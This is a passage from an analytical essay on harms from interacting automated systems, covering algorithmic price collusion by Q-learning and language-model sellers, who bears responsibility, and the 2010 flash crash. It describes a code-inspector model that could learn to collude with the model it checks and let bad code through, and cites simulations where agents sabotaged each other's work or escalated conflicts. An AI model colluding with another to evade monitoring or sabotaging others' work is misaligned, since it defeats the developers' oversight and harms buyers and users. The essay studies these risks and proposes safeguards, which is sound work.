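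Pricing algorithms differ in kind from human colluders in some ways. Trained Q-learning programs start a price war after a rival *raises* its price, which Epivent and Lambin note has no counterpart in documented human collusion. A more important difference may be that many firms can use the same model. A thousand managers setting prices will make different misjudgements, some too high and some too low, but if a thousand firms use one model with similar instructions, its misjudgements may all be in the same direction. Anthropic reports that 18 of 30 agents, told to build a game together, gave their first branch of code exactly the same name. Those agents had nearly identical instructions and backgrounds, and Anthropic expects more variety in practice, though still less than among people.

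### When ignorance ends

The claim that nobody intends the high prices becomes less convincing over time. A manager may start using a pricing program with no intention of keeping prices high, but later see margins rise and read in the program's notes that it is avoiding a price war. If the manager leaves it running, the firm has arguably chosen the high prices.

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* argues that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense. This does not protect the manager, because a court can still examine the manager's knowledge and choices. The difficulty is greater in the early months, when the harm has begun but nobody yet understands it. Higher profits alone would give the manager little evidence of collusion, because better demand forecasts could also have produced them. A program's notes can also describe collusion where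 there is none, as those of some language-model sellers did.

The wider argument requires only that such harm can *begin* without anyone intending it. Once people discover the harm, the question is who must stop it, and the liability rules discussed earlier apply. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "problem of many hands", in which so many agents contribute to a result that nobody can trace responsibility for it. Responsibility for prices is easier to trace. A market with two sellers has only two firms to investigate, and both have records of what they charged.

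### Similar systems and unfamiliar ones

Coordination collapsed when trained Q-learning programs were paired with new partners. This supports the claim that isolated tests miss the harm, but it also suggests that the harm will not spread easily. A program that can keep prices high only with the partner it trained with is a limited threat in a market where rivals enter and leave.

Language models weaken this objection because they can reach high prices in their first session together, but their coordination is fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, similar models kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 per cent when the sellers differed in patience, and to 7 per cent when they had unequal access to data. Adding sellers broke up the collusion, as did pairing a language model with a Q-learning program.

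Real firms differ in patience and data, so simulations with matched sellers probably overstate how much collusion would occur in most markets. The risk is greater where a few competitors use closely related models with the same information and similar instructions. This suggests that keeping the software in a market varied would be a fairly easy precaution, though not a reliable one, since some of Lee's mixed markets had higher profits than the uniform ones.

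### From prices to graver matters

Retaliation can keep prices high only if the same sellers meet repeatedly, can see what the others do, and all gain from restraint. Many dangerous situations lack at least one of these features. Two armies may fight only once, and hackers try to keep their actions hidden. Overpaying for a product by a fifth is also far less harmful than a catastrophe.

Some AI safety proposals have a structure similar to the pricing cases. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that several have one system check or challenge another, and would fail if the two cooperated. Suppose one model writes code, another inspects it, and the developer rewards both whenever the code passes. Over many rounds, the inspector could learn to let bad code through. Unlike buyers facing two rival sellers, the developer controls both systems as well as suffering from the failure, so it can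 change the rewards or bring in a different inspector. Anderson recommends always using a different model for monitoring, ideally one from a different family. The fragility that limits collusion between sellers would then help prevent collusion between the models.

In many other settings the danger is too little cooperation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a test by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which language models shared a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models avoided destroying the resource in only 54 per cent of cases. In a military simulation by Rivera and colleagues (2024), agents controlled eight countries, and all five models tested escalated conflicts even though peaceful options were available. Both results support the general claim that several systems can do serious harm together, at least in simulations. But in both, the harm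 came from a lack of the kind of restraint that makes prices too high in a market.

Training that reduces either conflict or collusion between agents may therefore worsen the other. Anthropic had three agents convert the same program into three different languages, without telling them about each other. They began to sabotage each other's work, and most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, a newer model, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, which is better for everyone involved. But the same readiness to make peace could raise prices if the agents were competing sellers. Anderson describes a tension between avoiding conflict and avoiding collusion, and nobody has shown how to train a model that reliably does both.

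### The flash crash

The flash crash is a useful comparison because it happened in a real market and did not depend on lasting relationships or a shared gain. American market regulators published their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises them, a trader triggered the crash while trying to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which follow the S&P 500 share index, to offset the risk of shares they already held. The trader's program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

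High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were soon passing contracts back and forth among themselves. According to official figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They raised volume without adding real demand, and the selling program's rule made it sell faster when volume rose. A full minute of trading at that pace would have made the program sell about 10,000 extra contracts in the next minute.

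According to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010), many firms that normally stand ready to buy individual shares then stopped buying, because their programs paused automatically when prices moved too far. Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm, but together the pauses removed buyers when they were most needed. Thousands of shares and funds lost up to 15 per cent of their value within minutes and then recovered. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some people in the industry found the official account unconvincing.

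If the official account is broadly right, the crash supports most of the five claims. Separate firms' programs followed their rules, and nobody planned the outcome. Anyone who sold at the bottom lost money. Testing one of the programs that paused would have shown only a firm protecting itself. The selling program is a less clear example, because anyone who read its rule could have seen that ignoring the price was risky.

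The crash also shows that harm of this kind can occur without repeated play. A feedback loop needs only one system's output to become another's input, which is common where automated systems share a market, a network or a power grid. The pricing studies are less relevant to such loops because they measure how sellers settle on high prices over thousands of rounds, not how often fast systems destabilise each other.

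The two kinds of harm also call for different safeguards. A crash is obvious within minutes, and an automatic halt gives people time to step in. High prices can build up for a year before anyone notices, as they seem to have done in Germany. A halt would do little about them, because trained Q-learning programs usually returned to their old prices after a disturbance and would probably do the same once trading resumed.
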